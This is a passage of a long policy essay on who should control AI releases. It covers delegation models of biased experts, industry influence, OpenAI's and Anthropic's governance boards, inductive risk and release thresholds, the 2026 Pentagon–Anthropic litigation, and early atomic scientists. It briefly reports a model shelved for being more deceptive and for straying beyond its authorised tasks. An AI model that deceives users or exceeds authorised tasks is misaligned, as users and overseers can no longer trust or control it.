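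More knowledge isn't always better. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) compares an expert with an amateur who has the same bias but can't tell some situations apart. When the bias is moderate, there is always some amateur who serves the principal better, because someone who can't tell two situations apart can't exploit the difference. A legislature might therefore do better with a competent generalist than with the best researcher at an AI company, even if both have the same bias.

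Real advisers may be franker than the theory predicts. In laboratory games, people often reveal more than would maximize their own payoffs, according to Hasani Balyani and colleagues. When they tested eight AI models in the expert's role, the models usually stated the truth plus their bias. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Several models could produce the vaguer, strategic answer when a prompt told them how many ranges to use. A company with a product to launch has stronger reasons to discover that strategy without being told.

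### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is that the public does not know b. The legislature can't observe an AI researcher's b directly, and it can't calculate b from her decisions because it never learns what the best policy was.

Moderate uncertainty about b does little harm. If the legislature thinks 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best single cap is about 0.78. The expected loss is then 0.011 if b is 0.1 and 0.056 if b is 0.3, both only slightly worse than if the legislature had known b. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, showed that a sufficiently risk-averse principal should set one cap for every expert, whatever the possible biases. A less risk-averse principal can gain by letting the expert choose between a moderate range and a set of options that includes extremes but bans the middle. The less biased experts pick the set with extremes,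 because they value being able to choose a low policy when the facts call for one.

A larger problem is that the legislature may not know the direction of the bias. A cap does not restrain a safety researcher who always wants a narrower release than the public does. If the legislature knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction, it can add a floor at b, so that the expert must choose between b and 1 − b. The floor does not constrain an expert who wants wide releases, because she would never have chosen anything below it. In practice, such a law might let an agency delay a release but not indefinitely, and approve one only with some safeguards.

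The expert in the model also knows the truth from the start, whereas real experts have to run tests. Ball and Gao studied an expert who must work to find out the facts. When her bias is small, the best mandate usually has a gap as well as a cap. The gap rules out the decision she would make if she had learned nothing, so she is worse off if she doesn't investigate. They also found conditions under which a slightly biased expert is better for the public than an unbiased one. The public would not have chosen the decision that the biased expert would make in ignorance, so forbidding it does the public less harm.

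Liang models a ministry in which only a junior official knows the truth and a senior official controls what reaches the minister. In that case, the minister may no longer do better by delegating the decision than by asking for advice. AI companies often work this way, since the staff who test a model rarely brief the government.

Policy can't be reduced to a single number, and members of the public want different policies. The bank that wants the hacking model this month and the hospital that wants a delay would each measure b from a different preferred policy. If a wide release could cause a catastrophe, squared distance is also too mild a penalty, and the cap should be lower than 1 − b.

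Finally, people have less reason to distrust advice that someone can check. In the model, nobody can verify the expert's messages. If outsiders could rerun her tests, they would catch her if she shifted the answer by 0.1. This is a good reason to worry about falling disclosure. United Nations University, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, reports that over 90% of notable models in 2025 came from industry. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

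A legislature can also consult several experts. Wolitzky describes a simple case in which two experts report separately and, if they disagree, the decision-maker chooses a policy they both hate. Both then tell the truth. He warns that the assumptions may not be realistic. The method would fail if the experts agreed on their story beforehand, which is easier if they work for the same few companies.

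### What pulls AI experts away from the public

Nobody can read b off a payslip, but some of the pressures on AI experts are visible.

An AI researcher at a leading company usually owns part of it. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. A researcher whose wealth depends on next month's release has a reason to find the test results reassuring. Even without lying, she may ask for a second opinion on the bad results but not on the good ones.

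Companies have long attracted most new specialists. According to the 2024 edition of the AI Index, about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2022, and 20% to academia. This may be changing. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the latest index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the two countries rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024 and that the growth went to academia. That would give governments more experts to consult who don't own shares in the companies, though fewer of them will have seen an unreleased frontier model.

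Academics aren't necessarily independent of the technology industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding was known had received money from big technology companies. They compared this to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison is harsh, because tobacco companies paid to hide a danger, while a company that pays for a doctoral student's computers may only want a good recruit. But a professor who needs a company's computing power for the next experiment has a reason not to annoy it.

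Governments tend to hire people who understand frontier models from AI companies, and the companies hire people who understand government. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to a senior post at Britain's AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. These moves spread knowledge between government and industry, and banning them would leave the institute with fewer people able to do its work. The danger is that officials who hope to work for a company will favor it while still in government.

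Some experts have an ideological bias that no rule on shareholdings would catch. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's head took a seat on OpenAI's board. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation was also paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Both camps seem sincere, and most voters belong to neither.

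Experts also expect better things from AI than the public does. Business Data Solutions reports that 73% of experts think AI will be good for jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The bias b is the difference that would remain if everyone agreed about what AI will do, so this 50-point gap doesn't measure it. The two groups disagree about the facts, and the experts may be right. Still, a public that expects to lose its jobs will probably weigh a delay differently from experts who expect to keep theirs.

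The companies with the strongest interests in AI have become more visible in Washington. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that the number of witnesses who testified to Congress about AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Of the 2025 witnesses, 37% came from industry and 15% from academia. The article also puts industry's earlier share at 13%, which is impossible with only five witnesses. Companies' own filings show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $300,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million, though its lobbying covered many issues besides AI.

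Election money is larger and goes to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. These sums don't measure how far each company's aims are from the public's, but they show that the experts' employers disagree, and a legislature can use that disagreement.

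### Companies that ask for rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Established firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups often can't, so a costly rule may help an established firm that asks for it.

Since May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, critics have accused AI companies of stoking fear to serve their own interests. The computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was a technology investor, so a non-expert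 who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount his accusation for the same reason.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has proposed his own regulatory scheme, replied that the company's record did not fit the charge. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Start-ups are also among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would lose business by harming them. This is a good reply to the concern about small companies, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would slow its large rivals, which may not already have the same safety procedures.

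OpenAI's record is harder to explain simply as capture. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials to lighten parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If a licence would have protected OpenAI from competitors, he had less reason to change his mind. He may have preferred general promises of regulation to any particular rule, or he may have come to worry more about Chinese rivals.

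In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. The leaders of a single AI company can have both kinds of motive, since they may believe that frontier models are dangerous and also notice that the rules would suit them. Arguing about motives may therefore be less useful than asking who would pay for a rule, who would enforce it, and whether it could stop the company that proposed it. SB 53 does fairly well on the first two questions. The standards authority that the leading companies are planning does badly on the second, because no government would oversee it.

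### Boards meant to hold a company to its purpose

Another way to deal with the difference between what experts and the public want is to give people without a financial interest authority over the experts who have one. Two of the leading AI companies have tried this.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Only a minority of directors could hold shares in the subsidiary.

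On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman had his job back five days after he was fired, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

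Employees had a financial reason to revolt. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. But many of them also liked him, and the board had given them hardly any reason to side with it. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. So the episode isn't a clear case of commercial interests defeating a board that was trying to protect safety. It does show that the legal right to dismiss the head of a company gives a board little power if the staff would rather leave with him. OpenAI's board could have kept the company's name and lost nearly everyone who knew how to build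 its models.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after former employees and others objected and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On safety questions, Delaware's conditions require the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

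The foundation formally kept the most important powers. But the caps on investors' profits are gone, and at first nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation also became one of the company's largest shareholders, with a 26% stake. It can spend more on good causes if the share price rises, which gives even its most selfless directors a reason to approve a profitable release. The attorneys general are a more independent check, since they don't own shares and can go to court.

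Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors, but they own no other shares in it. The original plan was for them to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. The trust's appointments to the board include Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

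The trust avoids one of the OpenAI board's weaknesses because the trustees don't run the company and can replace directors without managing the consequences day to day. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong, which is reasonable, but it also lets shareholders, whose interests the trust is supposed to balance, get rid of it if enough of them agree. The trustees are also not answerable to the public, and nobody outside the company voted for them.

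Suppose the trustees believed Anthropic was about to release the hacking model carelessly. They could use their seats to change the board, and the new directors could cancel the release. The company's engineers, many of whom own shares, might then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. A government agency that blocked the same release would be in a stronger position, because it would not need those engineers to stay.

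## Value choices made by the companies that build AI

Whoever blocks a model's release, whether a company's trustees or a government agency, will usually cite test results. But someone still has to decide how much danger is too much, and AI companies currently mostly decide this for themselves.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Certifying that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should require much better evidence than certifying a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".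 The argument from inductive risk is that nobody can manage this risk without judging which mistakes are worse.

Suppose testers conclude that there is a 5% chance that releasing the hacking model next month would cause serious harm. The company could err by releasing a model that does serious harm or by holding back one that would have been fine. Suppose a needless delay counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful release as a loss of 99. The expected loss from releasing the model is then 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, and the expected loss from withholding it is 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, so the company should withhold it. If a harmful release is only 9 times as bad as a needless delay, the expected loss from releasing the model falls to 0.45. This is less than the 0.95 from withholding it, so the company should release it.

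If p is the chance of serious harm and a harmful release is k times as bad as a needless delay, withholding the model is better when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(k + 1). The threshold is 1% when k is 99 and 10% when k is 9. At a 5% risk, withholding is better only if k is above 19, so two testers who agree about everything the model can do will disagree about releasing it if one puts k at 15 and the other at 25, and another year of tests might not bring them any closer.

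The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a 5% probability and let someone else decide what to do. An adviser should do this where possible, and it would leave the choice of k to a minister. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and had to decide whether the evidence for that was good enough.

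Heather Douglas made this answer more convincing in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by showing how values can affect the evidence itself. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Later reviewers counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of the rats' livers because some growths were borderline. A pathologist has more reason to count a borderline growth as a tumour if they fear missing a cause of cancer more than they fear needless regulation.

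AI testers have borderline cases too. Suppose the hacking model clearly breaks into a mock hospital network in 2 of 40 trials. In 4 others it reaches the patient records but stops before copying them. Its success rate is 5% if those four don't count and 15% if they do. If the company withholds any model that succeeds more than 10% of the time, the tester's decision about how to count those four trials determines whether this one is withheld. She should report both figures. But she also chose which networks to build, how long to let the model try and whether to give it a skilled human partner, and she can't report what would have happened under every other choice.

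None of this makes test results a matter of opinion. Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not stand in for evidence, so a tester worried about hospitals may run more trials but may not report a break-in that didn't happen. The choice of k also often makes little difference. If the chance of serious harm were 60%, for example, the company could justify a release only by claiming that a needless delay was worse than serious harm.

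### The thresholds companies set

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which of its models' abilities need special safeguards. The April 2025 version defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both thresholds are value judgments rather than scientific findings. If criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals and 200 patients died, the harm would exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. The definitions have different purposes, and OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms, so the gap doesn't prove that the company cares less about patients.

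Companies also choose whether the burden of proof is to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company's tests hadn't established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out. Given the same results, a company that required proof of danger could have released the model with ordinary safeguards.

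Competition can also change a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic weakened its own policy in 2026. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) quotes the company's co-founder Jared Kaplan, who said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". There is a respectable argument for this. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into hospitals, holding back a similar one protects fewer patients, so k really is lower. But the company will also lose customers to the rival while it waits, which makes delay more expensive for the company without making the hospitals any safer. An outsider can't easily tell which consideration moved the threshold.

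A company's standards can also keep a model off the market. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

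OpenAI gave up revenue by holding the model back, and no law required it to, so the decision counts against the view that people with shares in a company will always find its test results reassuring. But tests can only measure how often a model deceives its users, and deciding how much deception is too much is a value judgment. OpenAI could have released the model on the same results if its safety chief had been less cautious. Neither the people who might have benefited from the model nor those it might have harmed had a say in the standard.

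### Do experts and the public want different things?

Who sets the thresholds would matter less if the experts at these companies weighed harms and benefits as the public does. The best comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of the two groups, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public, were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

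The wording of the questions doesn't show that experts and the public disagree about the facts but agree about policy. An expert who wants companies to publish their test results and a voter who wants to ban frontier models could both say that the government won't go far enough. On jobs, the 73% of experts and 23% of the public often said to think AI will have a good effect were answering a question about how people *do* their jobs. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected fewer, which is a smaller gap.

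Experts' confidence in AI companies also varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company experts may know more about how careful their colleagues are, or they may trust their colleagues because they like them. Either way, a government that consulted only company experts would hear a more favorable view than one that consulted only university experts.

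Both Americans and AI researchers leaned towards caution on the pace of development in the 2026 polls. But the 63% of Americans who favoured a pause aren't comparable with the majority of AI researchers who wanted to slow or stop frontier development, because a researcher who wants everyone to go slightly slower belongs to that majority but might oppose a pause. The question about a pause also mentioned safeguards, which gives people a reason to say yes. The 86% of Americans who supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development are a more informative result, because that question included a drawback. But respondents may have imagined very different delays, from a week to ten years.

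None of these polls measures how many times worse people think a harmful release would be than a needless delay, so they don't show whether company staff would choose the same k as the public.

### Who should choose an AI system's values

Companies also make value choices during training, when they decide what a model should refuse to do. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of getting a model to follow rules from the problem of deciding what the rules should be. It calls a solution to the second problem epistocratic if it relies on moral theories or moral experts, and democratic if the people affected choose the rules.

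Knowing how to train a model to refuse a request helps only with the technical problem, so even someone who thinks experts should choose a model's values has no particular reason to pick the engineers who built it. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that people often confuse how a model is trained with who chooses its values. Some companies train a model on large numbers of human judgements about its answers, which sounds democratic, but a company could collect those judgements from a few philosophers. Others train it on a written list of principles, which sounds like the work of experts, but a company could ask the whole public to write the list.

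The case for a democratic approach starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and about whether there are right answers at all. If everyone could be certain that a rule was correct, that would be enough to justify it. Since they can't, supporters of the democratic approach hope to justify the rule politically, by giving everyone it affects a say.

The worry is that without that say, experts would be imposing their values on other people. Steingrüber and Baum think this could mean one of two things. The experts might have illegitimate authority, issuing commands that are supposed to give people a reason to obey, as a teacher does. Or they might illegitimately coerce people by restricting what they can do, as a police officer does. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed restricts its passenger without giving an order, so Steingrüber and Baum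 consider coercion the more pressing problem. In their view, the coercers are the people who set the car's rules.

To use this as an argument against leaving the choice to experts, a democrat has to establish four claims:

1. The rules built into an AI system can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An approach that relies on experts could not prevent illegitimate coercion.

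Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all of these claims. Whether a model coerces anyone depends on what alternatives people have. If users can easily buy meat elsewhere, an AI assistant that refuses to order it is no worse than a vegan shop, but it would be coercive if everyone had to shop through that assistant. The second claim requires people to be fairly sure that coercion is wrong, which is awkward for those who are unsure about morality in general. A rule might also be justified without a vote. For example, experts could weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, then choose the option with the best weighted total.

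As for the third claim, a democratic process needs rules of its own, such as equal votes, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those too. The few principles that everybody accepts may also give too little guidance to regulate a model. Experts could deal with the fourth claim by ensuring that people can choose between several models with different values.

In the end they favour a mixture for at least some uses of AI, because neither approach looks sufficient alone. They suggest that experts could settle some kinds of case and the public others, or that both could work on the same case, with the public saying which considerations matter and experts adding any it has missed. They also want safeguards against monopolies and against models whose values are too alike. They leave open the hard part, which is deciding who should make which decisions. Some companies have at least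 begun to ask members of the public about their models' values.

Their remedy for coercion, a variety of models with different values, works better for questions about meat than for hacking. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to attack the hospital's own network to find weak points, and the model refuses. If another company's model will help, nobody has coerced the team. But a criminal can also switch models, and the patients whose records he steals are not users of either one. Variety therefore protects users from the companies but exposes everyone else to whatever the most permissive model will do. Dangerous abilities need a rule that applies to every model, so somebody has to justify that rule to people who would have chosen a different one.

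### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over limits of this kind on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for them, so that they could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contracts. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce them. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility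 clearance with the limits in place, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous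 to use and too important to do without.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

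Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. She concluded that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and that this violated the company's right to free speech.

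The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under a 2018 law with a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but it trains each new version, and Katsas wrote that the military can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Unlike Lin, he thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

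Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes, and she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

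On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expected the court to agree as of 20 November, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work under the 2018 law, but the other designation and the wider boycott are unlawful.

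### The case for elected control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes the best version of this argument. According to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who disagrees with him, Luckey argues that even a term like "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires judgement. Someone has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a supplier that wrote the term into a contract would have some say in those decisions.

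Anthropic's limits have the same problem. Suppose software picks 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes. The officer's lawyers might say a human made the decisions, while Anthropic's might say this was autonomous warfare. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

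Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point in a remark that people now quote as a general statement that AI companies are not elected. He made it in a question-and-answer session on X on 28 February 2026, while defending OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, announced the day before. He expressed surprise at how much debate there was about whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power. So he was talking about what the government may do with a model it has bought. He did not offer to let elected officials decide which models OpenAI releases, and a year earlier he had told senators that requiring their approval would be disastrous. The principle is a good one, but it would apply to the release of models as well as to the government's use of them.

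### What Anthropic claimed to know

Anthropic said it was contributing expertise. In January 2026 Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

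The claim about weapons is the kind Rudner described. Anthropic probably knows better than the Pentagon how often Claude misidentifies something. But "reliably enough" also depends on how bad it is to kill the wrong person compared with losing a battle for lack of a faster weapon, and officers and elected officials have at least as much standing as Anthropic to weigh those harms.

The limit on surveillance rests much less on technical knowledge. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it concerns law and liberty, on which AI researchers have no special authority. If Claude became almost perfectly accurate, the stated objection to using it in weapons would weaken, while the objection to using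 it for surveillance would get stronger. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which suggests that it was never only giving technical advice.

A company doesn't need expertise to refuse to do something it thinks is wrong, though. Wiblin thinks Luckey's question, "Do we believe in democracy?", confuses believing that elected leaders should command the army with having to work on whatever those leaders want. In Wiblin's view, a country is less democratic if its government can ruin people for declining to help with a project they oppose. Wiblin grants that the military might reasonably end the contract because it prefers suppliers with fewer scruples, and objects only to the punishment.

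This is a strong reply to the charge that refusing was undemocratic, but some of Wiblin's other points are weaker. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to limit what the military does with their products as wanted the military to decide for itself. As he describes it, the poll offered a choice between companies and generals and didn't mention Congress, so it doesn't show that people want companies to set the limits if legislators could do it. He also suggests that a far-sighted secretary of defence might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. But a successor who disliked the limits could stop buying from the company, which is roughly what Hegseth did.

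### Contracts and public law

Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the designation a brazen abuse of power, but he thinks the company was the wrong body to set those limits. In his view, a company that attaches such conditions to a defence contract is making public policy for almost 350 million Americans, who can't vote its leaders out. He calls this "reverse regulation", because a private firm is setting rules for the government. He thinks Anthropic's claim to act for everyone's good makes this worse, because an oil company that lobbies for its own interests at least leaves the public interest to somebody else.

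He also thinks contracts protect people poorly. A new chief executive or board could quietly revise the terms. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and its new shareholders may not want to lose money over a principle. The company almost certainly can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude in some classified settings, and if it discovered a breach, a court would be very reluctant to interfere with a military operation. So the limits depend on the government's good faith, which Anthropic doubted in the first place.

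These objections are convincing, and Anthropic has conceded part of the principle. When the government made Anthropic disable its newest models that June, the company asked for a transparent statutory process instead.

Gantt's claim that private limits crowd out public ones is more doubtful. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested, held a hearing or learned anything about the administration's plans, and the pressure for a law would have faded. Congress passed its 1978 law on intelligence surveillance only after investigators had exposed years of spying on Americans. But the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms, which led to a national argument and two court cases. If Anthropic had given in, the public might have heard nothing, and it is not clear that Congress would have acted sooner. In the meantime, "all lawful uses" would have left the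 decision to the executive wherever the law was out of date or didn't cover a use.

### Refusing to supply a tool and governing its use

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several different powers as one. A company can have more or less control over what a government does with its product:

| What the company does | What the government can still do |
|---|---|
| Refuses to sell the model | Buy or build another one |
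| Sells it with fixed limits in the contract | Use it for everything else, and another model for the excluded uses |
| Sells it and decides on exceptions case by case | Use it for an excluded purpose only if the company agrees in time |
| Keeps a technical means of switching it off | Use it until the company objects |

A company that refuses to sell its product binds nobody, so it isn't claiming political authority. Anthropic's contracts put it in the second row, because it asked the Pentagon to accept two restrictions in exchange for the product. The Pentagon accused it of wanting much more, and Michael wrote that it had demanded "an approval role" in military operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence of any other restriction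 on the chain of command. If Michael's account is accurate, his complaint is fair. Anthropic presumably meant the exceptions as a concession, but a company that grants exceptions during a war has more power over the war than one that always refuses them.

The government's response can also vary in severity. Lin, Thayer and Wiblin all accept that the Pentagon may choose a different supplier. Hegseth went well beyond that when he told every military contractor to cut all ties with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence. He also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which would have taken away its right to refuse.

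A company's refusal has more power when the customer has fewer other suppliers. Similarly, an AI assistant's refusal to order meat is coercive only if there is no other way to buy it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal left him free to do what he wanted. The limits would have constrained him if every company with a frontier model had imposed them.

Something like that has happened with executions. Drug companies that did not want their products used to kill people stopped selling them for lethal injections, and Pfizer did the same in 2016. Each company was only declining a sale, which it had every right to do. But South Carolina could not get the drugs and carried out no executions for 13 years, although the death penalty remained lawful there. Its legislators eventually passed a law that kept suppliers' names secret, the state found a seller, and executions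 resumed in 2024.

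## What happened when scientists sought control of atomic energy and gene splicing

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb and the biologists who learned to splice genes thirty years later understood their new and dangerous technologies better than anyone else, and both groups wanted a say in how governments would control them. The physicists could not withhold the bomb, because the American government already owned it, along with the laboratories and the uranium. The biologists were able to withhold some of their work, and they stopped some of their own experiments for a few months.

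### Physicists against a surprise attack

In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues urged the American secretary of war not to drop an atomic bomb on Japan without warning. All seven worked at the University of Chicago's wartime atomic laboratory, and their chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. They knew roughly how much of a city the bomb would destroy at a time when hardly anyone outside the project knew the bomb existed.

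The scientists did not think their knowledge entitled them to decide policy. In the Franck Report they wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They described themselves as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a grave danger and therefore had a duty to offer suggestions.

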